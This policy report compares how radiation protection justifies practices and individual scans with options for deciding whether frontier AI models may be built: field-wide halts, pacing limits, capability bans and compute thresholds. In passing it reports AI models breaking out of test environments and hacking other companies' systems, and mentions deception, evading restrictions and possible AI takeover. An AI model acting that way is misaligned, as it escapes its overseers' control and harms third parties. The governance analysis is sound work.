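# Generic versus model-by-model decisions on whether frontier AI may be built

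## How radiation protection approves a practice and then a patient

Any system for licensing a dangerous activity needs a unit of decision, which is what a single approval or refusal covers. A government can approve nuclear power as a whole, one reactor design, or one reactor at one site, and each decision requires different evidence. Governments that want a say over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same choice. They could rule on building such models in general, on a class of them, or on each model a company proposes. Radiation protection has a long record of decisions at several of these levels. Regulators usually approve a type of activity once, for everyone. In medicine, the profession approves a type of examination, and doctors then decide again for each patient.

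### Justification, practices and classes

Nearly all international standards and national regulations on radiation protection build on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103 (2007), have three principles. The first is justification: "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm." The second, optimisation, means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable in activities that are already justified. The third, dose limits, caps the total dose for workers and the public, but not for patients.

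In weighing good against harm, ICRP counts an activity's other risks, costs and benefits as well as its radiation, and notes that radiation is sometimes a small part of the total. For that reason, it requires only that the net benefit be positive. In ICRP's view, finding the best available alternative is beyond the job of a radiation authority.

This bar applies to practices. A practice is a human activity that can increase people's exposure to radiation and that someone plans and manages in advance. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) and the UK government's guidance on the Regulations (2019) show how British law uses the term. Examples include nuclear power generation, the use of X-rays to inspect industrial parts, and flying an aircraft, which exposes the crew to cosmic radiation.

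A practice includes everything that follows from it. The UK government, for example, treats a nuclear power plant's fuel supply, waste and eventual dismantling as part of generating the power. An applicant must therefore weigh the harm from the waste at the start. The rule also helps operators, because dismantling an old plant needs no separate justification, even if nobody considered dismantling when the plant won approval.

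Each justification decision applies to a legal category called a class or type of practice. (British law does not distinguish between "class" and "type".) A class can be wide or narrow. The UK government's test for its width is whether the uses inside it have broadly similar benefits and harms. Industrial radiography qualifies as a broad class, although some firms work in fixed installations and others carry portable equipment between sites. Nuclear power generation is probably too broad for one decision, since reactor designs can differ substantially in their benefits and risks. Ministers can also attach conditions to a decision, and these then set the limits of the class.

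### Three decisions in medicine

ICRP introduced the principle of justification in 1977 and divided it into three levels for medicine in Publication 73 (1996), according to ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification*. Publication 103 keeps the division. Medicine needs its own scheme because the same person receives the dose and the benefit, and the doctor gives the dose on purpose. A dose limit might spoil the diagnosis or treatment, so protecting patients depends more on justification than protecting anyone else does.

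The broadest of the three decisions is whether to use radiation in medicine at all. ICRP accepts that this use does patients more good than harm, says the point can now be taken for granted, and does not discuss it further. Nobody meets to decide the question or gathers evidence on it.

The next decision is whether a defined procedure for a defined purpose, such as a chest X-ray for people with relevant symptoms, will usually improve diagnosis or treatment, or supply information that doctors need. National and international professional bodies make this decision with health and radiation authorities, and they should review it as new evidence emerges. Doctors receive the results as referral guidelines. Justification depends on the purpose as well as the type of scan. *How to manage accidental and unintended exposure in radiology*, a white paper from the European Society of Radiology, gives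 the example of an abdominal CT scan, which is justified for patients with symptoms of a ruptured aortic aneurysm but not for a child with focal liver lesions.

The evidence for these procedure-level decisions is patchy. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine*, in a draft from January 2007, says that doctors read about new uses of radiation in journals, where the first case reports tend to be over-optimistic and larger randomised studies later show where the technique is appropriate. Radiotherapy trials can measure survival after one or five years, while the benefit of diagnosis is very hard to quantify. Mammography is one of the few diagnostic areas with studies careful enough for a reasonable cost-benefit analysis. Even a routine chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia may increase the doctor's confidence more than it improves the outcome. The draft acknowledges that most assessments rest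 on experience, professional judgement and common sense.

The answers can also differ between countries. ICRP's example is chest fluoroscopy, a live X-ray image of the lungs. A rich country would normally choose an ordinary chest X-ray, which has a better ratio of benefit to harm. A poorer country may reasonably use fluoroscopy if it still brings a net benefit and nothing better is available.

Last, ICRP asks whether this particular use will do the individual patient more good than harm, and it wants an answer before the exposure. *Justification and optimization*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which turns much of ICRP's advice into safety standards, explains that two people share the decision. They are the referring doctor, who knows the patient's history, and the radiological practitioner, often a radiologist, who knows the procedure. The IAEA wants the practitioner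 to treat a referral as a request for an opinion, so the practitioner can turn it down.

### One scan, followed through

Suppose a 30-year-old woman arrives at a hospital breathless, with a sharp pain in her chest. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Computed tomography (CT) pulmonary angiography would show such a clot. Staff inject a dye that stands out on X-rays, and the scanner uses X-ray measurements from many angles to create cross-sectional images of the lung's arteries.

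May hospitals point X-rays at patients at all? Neither doctor gives this a thought, and under ICRP's scheme neither needs to.

They can also look up whether this scan is a sound way to look for clots in the lung. Radiologists used to rely on a nuclear medicine scan, which uses small amounts of radioactive material to compare the flow of air and blood through the lungs. ICRP reports in the same draft that CT has largely replaced it now that scanners are fast enough. ICRP classes the switch as a change in professional approach and training. Governments rarely eliminate a procedure, and ICRP remarks that radiation dose plays a minor role when doctors take up or abandon one.

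The remaining decision is whether the woman herself should have the scan. The IAEA says the referring doctor should ask whether she has already had it, whether she needs it, whether she needs it now, and whether it is the best way to answer the clinical question, given that ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging might do so without ionising radiation. Publication 103 adds the expected dose and the patient's characteristics to these considerations. If she is pregnant, for instance, the decision calls for special care, but ICRP's general view is that when a diagnostic X-ray examination is medically indicated, going without it is almost always more dangerous to the mother than the examination is to the fetus.

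The scan slightly raises the patient's chance of cancer. ICRP's draft puts the lifetime risk from a single radiological examination between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. That risk is worth taking for a woman who may have a clot in her lung. If another hospital scanned her yesterday and found the arteries clear, and nothing has changed since, a second scan would add to her risk without benefiting her.

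If the radiologist finds yesterday's scan and refuses a new one, the refusal applies only to this patient. CT pulmonary angiography remains justified for the next patient with the same symptoms, and the decision doesn't address whether medicine should use radiation at all. Approving the scan would likewise add nothing to the general case for CT. Experience with patients does eventually inform the guidelines through studies and periodic review, but that is a separate process with its own evidence and its own people.

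A doctor deciding about an individual patient can refuse a scan that the guidelines allow and occasionally approve one that they do not. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) requires member states to ensure that new types of medical practice are justified before general adoption and that every individual exposure is justified in advance. If a type of practice fails the general test, a doctor may still justify a single exposure of that type in special circumstances, but must decide case by case and document the decision. British clinicians have the same discretion.

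Deciding whether a procedure is justified for an individual patient is often quick in routine work. Under ICRP's January 2007 draft, a simple examination of a patient with the standard symptoms needs only a check that the information does not already exist. The draft reserves a full individual judgement for complex procedures, such as some on the heart and the brain. Hospitals can speed up the decision further by writing referral criteria and patient categories in advance. Much of the individual decision then becomes generic again, with the doctor confirming that the patient fits the category.

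### Generic approval outside medicine

Outside medicine, individual exposures mostly don't need their own justification. A paragraph in the European directive's chapter on *Justification and Regulatory Control of Practices* requires practices that expose workers and the public to be justified as a class or type. The neighbouring paragraph, which *Summary of the European Directive 2013/59/Euratom* reprints for radiologists, requires medical practices to be justified both as a class and for each exposure.

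Outside medicine, a site licence takes the place of the decision about the individual patient. In its safety guide GSG-5, *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014), the IAEA tells governments to specify which types of practice they consider justified. A company that wants to carry out one of these practices must still seek an authorisation for its own operation, or an exemption. The authorisation sets conditions for keeping doses down and within the limits. In Britain, too, a generic decision does not permit anyone to start work, and companies must then satisfy licensing, planning and environmental rules. An inspector who licenses a firm to X-ray pipelines asks about its shielding and training, and does not need to ask whether the country should allow industrial radiography.

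There are decent reasons for deciding only at the level of the class. A patient's circumstances can make a usually justified scan do more harm than good, whereas the balance of benefit and harm in industrial radiography should be similar from one firm to the next, provided the government has defined the class well. The people who bear the risk are also often different from the people who benefit. ICRP accepts this, since governments judge the overall benefit to society, which need not be a benefit to each individual. Sometimes a case-by-case decision is impractical, and *Fit for purpose*, a German contribution to ICRP's next recommendations, calls the generic decision crucial in such cases.

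The IAEA also observes that a radiation regulator can estimate the harm from radiation but is unlikely to have any special skill in judging other harms or the benefits to society. An official who decides alone may end up imposing personal views. The IAEA therefore recommends wide consultation and expects governments themselves to make strategic choices, such as whether to start a nuclear power programme or screen airline passengers with X-rays. Few countries could repeat this process for every site.

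The pattern has exceptions. British prisons and ports X-ray people to find hidden objects, and when the equipment is not medical, the operator must either justify each exposure or regularly review the scheme and report to the government. ICRP (2025) reports that one of its task groups is exploring whether to extend the three levels from medicine to some non-medical uses. A generic decision can also prohibit a practice. The IAEA's standards rule out radioactive toys and jewellery, and X-ray pictures of people as art or publicity, without assessing each toy or picture.

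### Practices that nobody approved

Many practices now considered justified never went through a decision. They were already widespread in medicine and industry when ICRP stated the principle, and people continued to use them. According to the IAEA's guide, their justification was generally implicit.

British law uses a date to separate new practices from existing ones. Under the Regulations, a class or type of practice is new if nobody carried it out in the United Kingdom before 6 February 2018, or if people did so only in breach of a duty to get it justified first. Nobody may begin a new class until ministers have found it justified, but an existing class may continue unless ministers decide that it is unjustified. The date was 13 May 2000 until amendments in 2018 moved it. Anyone affected by the change whose practice was new in law but already under way before 18 April 2018 had six months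 to apply for a decision and could continue until it was made.

The UK government's list of existing classes covers 31 areas, including Magnox power stations (an early British reactor type), smoke detectors, china clay extraction and computed tomography for medical diagnosis. The government describes the list as incomplete and adds to it as evidence of older practices turns up. British law on classes therefore allows the breathless woman's CT scan because hospitals were already using CT for diagnosis in early 2018.

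An existing practice can still lose its approval. Anyone may ask for a review based on new and important evidence about what the practice achieves or causes, or about other techniques with the same aim, and ministers can start a review themselves. But the promoter of a new class must supply an appraisal of its benefits and harms before the practice can begin, whereas an existing practice continues while someone else looks for evidence. That evidence must date from after the cut-off or the last published decision. It can therefore matter a great deal whether an activity is new or a variation on an old one. The Secretary of State settles disputes about this by comparing the activity's benefits and harms with those of the existing classes.

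### The same question for frontier AI

In this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers get those numbers by training, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model while software gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or improve a model. Engineers call this computing power compute and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

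A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As developers build more capable models, a frontier model can become an ordinary one within a year or so, even if it has not changed.

A government can fairly easily adapt ICRP's question and ask whether building "such a model" does more good than harm. It is harder to decide what "such a model" should cover, and there are four main options.

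| Unit of decision | What one yes or no covers | Nearest relative in radiation protection |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier development as a whole | All work on building frontier models, by any company | Radiation in medicine, or a national nuclear power programme |
| A capability class | Every model that can do certain things, whatever its developer spent on training | A class or type of practice, which groups uses with similar benefits and harms |
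| A compute threshold | Every model whose training took more than a set number of FLOP | The 5-kilovolt line for electrical equipment in British law |
| Each model or training run | One model, or one run | One scan for one patient |

Of the four, the compute threshold has the loosest counterpart in radiation protection. In Britain, running electrical equipment that emits ionising radiation counts as a practice if the equipment has components working at more than 5 kilovolts. The voltage is easy to measure, so an owner can tell whether the law applies, but whether the use is justified still depends on what the equipment is for.

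## Deciding on frontier development as a whole

The broadest option is a single decision that covers all work on frontier models, whichever company does it. Among people who debate the question this broadly, some want development to go ahead, some want it halted, and others want it slowed.

### Why judge the activity and not the model

Suppose a regulator refuses a training run because the model looks too dangerous, and a few months later a rival with similar chips and methods trains a comparable model, possibly in another country. The refusal has caused a short delay and cost one company some money. Approving the run wouldn't have changed much either, since comparable models were coming anyway. An official who looks only at what each new model adds can therefore find a respectable reason to approve nearly all of them, even before anyone adds up the separate risks. Through these separate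 approvals, the industry reaches a level of capability that nobody decided to allow.

Developers also respond to one another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both remarks appear in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that would halt the construction of AI data centres. Either man could cancel a training run at his own company, but they want a decision that binds their competitors, and a ruling on one run can't do that.

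Amodei says a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its lead also accelerates the field. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, part of the good or harm from a model comes from how competitors respond to it, which testing the model won't reveal.

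Some effects pass from one model to another more directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can distil American models (train their own models on the outputs) or steal models and algorithms. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones.

The largest benefits and harms are hard to attribute to any one model. The Senate bill's findings include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that happens, regulators will not be able to trace the losses to particular models. The findings also cite an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Enthusiasts talk in equally general terms about faster medical research and higher productivity.

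### A general yes

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues for allowing frontier development. It was responding to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new regulator was ready. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It considers the benefits already tangible and many of the direst risks still speculative. It also argues that China would continue development anyway, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

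ITIF wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress, and it does not call for development without rules. Approving frontier development in general still leaves room for decisions about individual models, much as ICRP's acceptance of radiation in medicine leaves a radiologist free to refuse a scan.

The contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks is weaker than it looks. The tangible benefits come from existing models and would remain even if no new models were built. A decision about further development depends on what the next models will do, and ITIF is forecasting that too. Some harms have also already happened. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs points out that companies' own models have broken out of test environments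 and hacked other companies' systems. Those incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but anyone weighing the benefits of frontier development against its harms would have to count them.

The point about China is stronger. ICRP applies its principle to decisions, including a decision to stop. If America halted and someone else built much the same models somewhat later, the halt could do more harm than good, even if frontier development also does more harm than good.

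A government that wants to allow frontier development also has very little to do, because development is already under way and will continue until somebody stops it. Like many older uses of radiation, it began without a formal justification decision.

### What the data centre moratorium would halt

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, or S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Its text is mostly about buildings. From the day it became law, the bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre.

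The bill covers a site if its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers a site if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has equipment for cooling its components with liquid. That hardware test doesn't mention AI, so a large supercomputer for weather forecasting might well qualify.

Training could continue under S. 4214's moratorium. A company with a finished data centre could begin a new frontier run there the day after the bill passed, and could move chips from serving customers to training. Its engineers could keep improving their methods. Yet the moratorium would block a new site intended only to run existing models for hospitals. The bill therefore restricts one input to frontier development, physical computing capacity, and does so for every other use of AI as well. This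 is an imprecise way to pause frontier development, although it has the practical advantage that construction sites are hard to hide. The Secretary of Energy could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and meet a list of conditions. Under these laws, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The economic gains from AI would have to benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities would get the power to reject them.

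Much of this list has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The condition on product approval matters most here because it would move from one general decision to decisions about individual products. Congress would halt data centre construction across the country until the government was ready to judge each AI product before release. The halt is a way to force the government to set up that review. Even then, a developer could still train a model and use it in-house without approval, because review would be required only before release.

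The bill partly addresses the objection about China. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. How much this would slow Chinese developers depends on the chips they already own, can make themselves or can smuggle in.

### Limiting the pace

A government can also allow frontier development but limit its speed. Advocates call this pacing, which Lifland and colleagues define as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a country or in the world. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder if it means stopping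 and then resuming from a worse position. He prefers pacing because a government could speed up when it was comfortable with security and slow down when its institutions were struggling.

The most developed legal version is in the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, sponsored by Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The sponsors released an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. The draft would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful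 human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people.

A bound on inputs might work like this, using invented numbers. A company uses 100 units of compute this year to develop its models, and would triple that every year if left alone. CAISI requires it to keep growth to 50 per cent a year. The company may then use 150 units next year instead of 300, and 225 the year after instead of 900. It can spend the 225 units on one large training run or dozens of small ones, and CAISI need not approve any of them under this rule. It reaches 900 units after nearly five and a half years instead of two.

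Better methods would remove much of that delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers double what each unit of compute can achieve every year. Without the bound, the company has 36 times its original effective compute after two years. With the bound, its effective compute triples each year, so it reaches the same point in about three and a quarter years. The delay shrinks from almost three and a half years to about fifteen months. In practice, researchers would probably find improvements more slowly under the bound, because they need compute for their experiments.

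A limit on each company's growth may also fail to limit total growth. Three companies using 100 units of compute each could all grow by the permitted 50 per cent, while two newcomers, with no previous year to measure against, start at 150 units each. Total compute would then rise from 300 units to 750 without anyone breaking the rule. To control the overall pace, a government would need a shared compute budget or a rule for new entrants.

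A bound on capabilities would use a score instead. If a company's best model scored 60 on an agreed set of tests and the rule allowed ten more points a year, the company could build a model that scored 70 by any method it liked. Better methods would no longer be a loophole. But the company might learn only after training the model that it had exceeded the bound.

Pretraining loss could help with that problem. It measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, and developers can use it to forecast a model's strength. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The pace of development would then depend on progress in safety rather than on the calendar.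 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea from Anthropic's side but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable.

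A cap on compute for research is another way to limit inputs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to an independent audit, and then move some of it away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They say a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

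Any such cap needs a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that companies can't evade by relabelling their work and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies should be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety and because public access to models spreads power and information. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than fail to count actual capabilities research.

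Auditing would be hard too. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade nearly any limit on inputs by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. In the longer version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If so, a company at a 15 per cent cap might be able to hide a meaningful amount of research, but not most of it.

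### The frontier moves, and the models differ

A decision about frontier development comes to cover different models as AI advances. In March 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If Congress had made that threshold a permanent limit, it would now cover many ordinary models. If a government had instead studied GPT-4 and approved frontier development in 2023, its approval would have extended to later models that hacked other companies' systems, even though the government had examined none of them.

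Governments can set an expiry date for an approval, or reopen it when new evidence arrives, as British ministers can with a class of radiation practice. A pace limit adapts better because each year's allowance starts from the previous year's level and so moves with the frontier, but it still has to start in time. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At the hypothetical growth rate above, a company's compute would grow more than fivefold in those 18 months.

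A single verdict also has to cover very different models. Like nuclear power generation, frontier development is probably too broad to pass the UK government's test for a single class. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, what safeguards it adds, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something seems wrong. If so, it is hard to say whether frontier development does more good than harm without specifying who is doing it.

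Ministers could approve frontier development in general on the condition that it is done carefully. Someone would then have to check each developer and probably each model, so the general decision would still require case-by-case ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors seem to accept this. Besides limiting the pace of development, their draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

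The objection is weaker against decisions about the industry as a whole. Decisions about how fast the industry should grow, or whether companies may hand AI research over to AI entirely, don't depend much on the merits of a particular model. CAISI could set a limit on compute without knowing whether one company's next system was safer than another's. It would need good figures on the industry. A separate bill from Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors.

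### What a halt would cost

If advanced AI helps medicine as much as ITIF and Amodei expect, a long halt would delay treatments, and some patients would die waiting for them. Advocates of a halt can reply that existing models would remain available, and researchers have hardly exhausted what those can do. This reply works poorly for S. 4214, because a freeze on data centres would also limit how many people could use existing models. It works much better for Larsen and Dean's proposal, because the compute taken from research would mostly go to customers.

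The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate should gladly accept a few years' delay if it would substantially reduce the risk, but very little delay otherwise. This is a problem for S. 4214, because a long argument in Congress over electricity bills and union jobs would extend the moratorium without making AI any safer. Pachocki's proposal at least makes each step forward conditional on progress in understanding and monitoring models.

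China remains the hardest problem for any American halt. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues on game-theoretic grounds that a slowdown by one country doesn't work, and goes through methods each side could use to check on the other. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone, because a slower American industry would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less worth stealing, which would slow China somewhat too. How much China would slow depends on how heavily its developers rely on American work.

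None of this favours deciding model by model. A regulator that refuses one American model leaves its Chinese competitors in place, and its American ones too. If rivals will build what one developer is refused, the decision needs to cover more of those rivals. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and the employees call for an international effort in their open letter.

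## Deciding by what a model can do

A government could also decide whether models with a particular dangerous ability may be built. The decision would still bind every developer in the country at once, but they could keep building models without that ability.

### The case for a capability line

The harm a model can cause depends on what it can do, such as help an amateur make a nerve agent or break into an electricity company's network. A huge model trained only to forecast the weather can't help anyone make a nerve agent, however much its training cost. A small model distilled from a dangerous one may be nearly as dangerous as the original. If the law applies to any model with a given ability, a developer can't escape it by finding a cheaper way to train one.

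The definition of a capability class also doesn't need to change as frontier models improve, because help with making a nerve agent is about as dangerous today as it was when GPT-4 was new. Voters can also have a view on whether anyone should build AI that people can't switch off, while few have one on a training compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP.

A class of models defined by a dangerous ability only partly meets the UK government's test of broadly similar benefits and harms. Such models can do similar harm, but their benefits depend on who uses them. A model that finds security flaws, for example, helps both people who repair software and people who attack it.

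### What the Act would ban

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Some people who build frontier models support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind whom Cappelletti (2026) quotes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

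The Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published with the announcement defines this as AI that can either "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The sponsors had reworded the first part by the time they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the new wording as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This excludes a system that only equals human performance, which the summary's definition would have covered.

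The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human level. Without that phrase, a company could train a model with a prohibited ability, teach it to refuse the relevant requests, and argue that the finished product lacked the ability. Anyone who later removed the refusals would have the prohibited model. American machine gun law similarly covers weapons that someone can readily restore to automatic fire. But methods of modifying AI models keep improving, so a model that is hard to upgrade at release might be easy to upgrade two years later. It would then enter the banned class without having changed.

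The bill would ban more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

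The Act would place a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, start immediately, and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the charter as a permit to work on such systems. Companies would have to give the department full access to their data centres and other infrastructure, and the department's head could adjust the threshold for "advanced" as the technology changed. According to Roll Call, a company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

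The Act therefore uses several units of decision. It bans a capability class, pauses everything above a compute threshold, and then licenses companies and approves individual models. The sponsors had a practical reason to define the pause by compute. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

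### Conditional bans and company thresholds

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Sanders's office quotes it in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

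This resembles the British rule that nobody may begin a new class of radiation practice until ministers have found it justified. The Act's permanent ban is closer to the IAEA's rule against radioactive toys. The Statement also sets a much higher bar for what counts as superintelligence. Its introduction describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas the Act's first definition requires a system to outperform humans in most domains.

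The Statement's first condition would be hard to meet. Before anyone built a superintelligence, scientists would have to agree that developers could control it, based on evidence from weaker systems. People who think the risk includes human extinction may consider that reasonable. Others will see it as a permanent ban, since someone can always object that the weaker systems aren't similar enough.

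A British bill also targets superintelligent AI as a class. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law.

AI companies already set their own capability thresholds, but a model that crosses one can usually still go ahead with stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for cybersecurity, requiring safeguards before release for a "High" model and during development as well for a "Critical" one. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and has released both.

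Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with new types. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

The companies have also promised to stop in some circumstances. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes a 2025 pledge from OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model outgrows its ability to operate safely and the safeguards are not in place. It quotes similar promises from Meta and Anthropic. These pledges allow a company to continue if it develops good enough safeguards, whereas the Act would ban superintelligence regardless of safeguards.

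### Deciding before there is a model to test

A doctor who approves a CT scan knows what the scanner does, but a government that wants to stop people from building a class of models has to decide before training, when nobody knows for certain whether a proposed model will belong to the class. If it waits for test results, the model will already exist, and someone could steal it or it could escape. Sanders's office seems to have allowed for this, since the new department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

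Developers can predict some features of a large model from small ones. They train a series of small models by the same method, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve such as

L = aC^(−b) + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are positive numbers that make the curve fit the results. As compute grows, the loss falls smoothly towards c. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

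This works less well for dangerous abilities. A small fall in loss can come with a large rise in how much a model gets done, particularly on long tasks. Suppose an attack requires 50 steps in a row, each with the same chance of success and no retries. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack about once in 200 tries. At 95 per cent it succeeds about once in 13 tries, and at 99 per cent about three times in five. An evaluator who records only completed attacks will therefore see a model go from nearly useless to dangerous after small gains in reliability at each step.

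Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. If so, evaluators can better forecast a larger model's abilities by recording how far each smaller model gets through a task. The forecast still depends on the larger model being trained the same way as the smaller ones, but much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning and the tools developers add afterwards.

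### From no successes to success every time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an example on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

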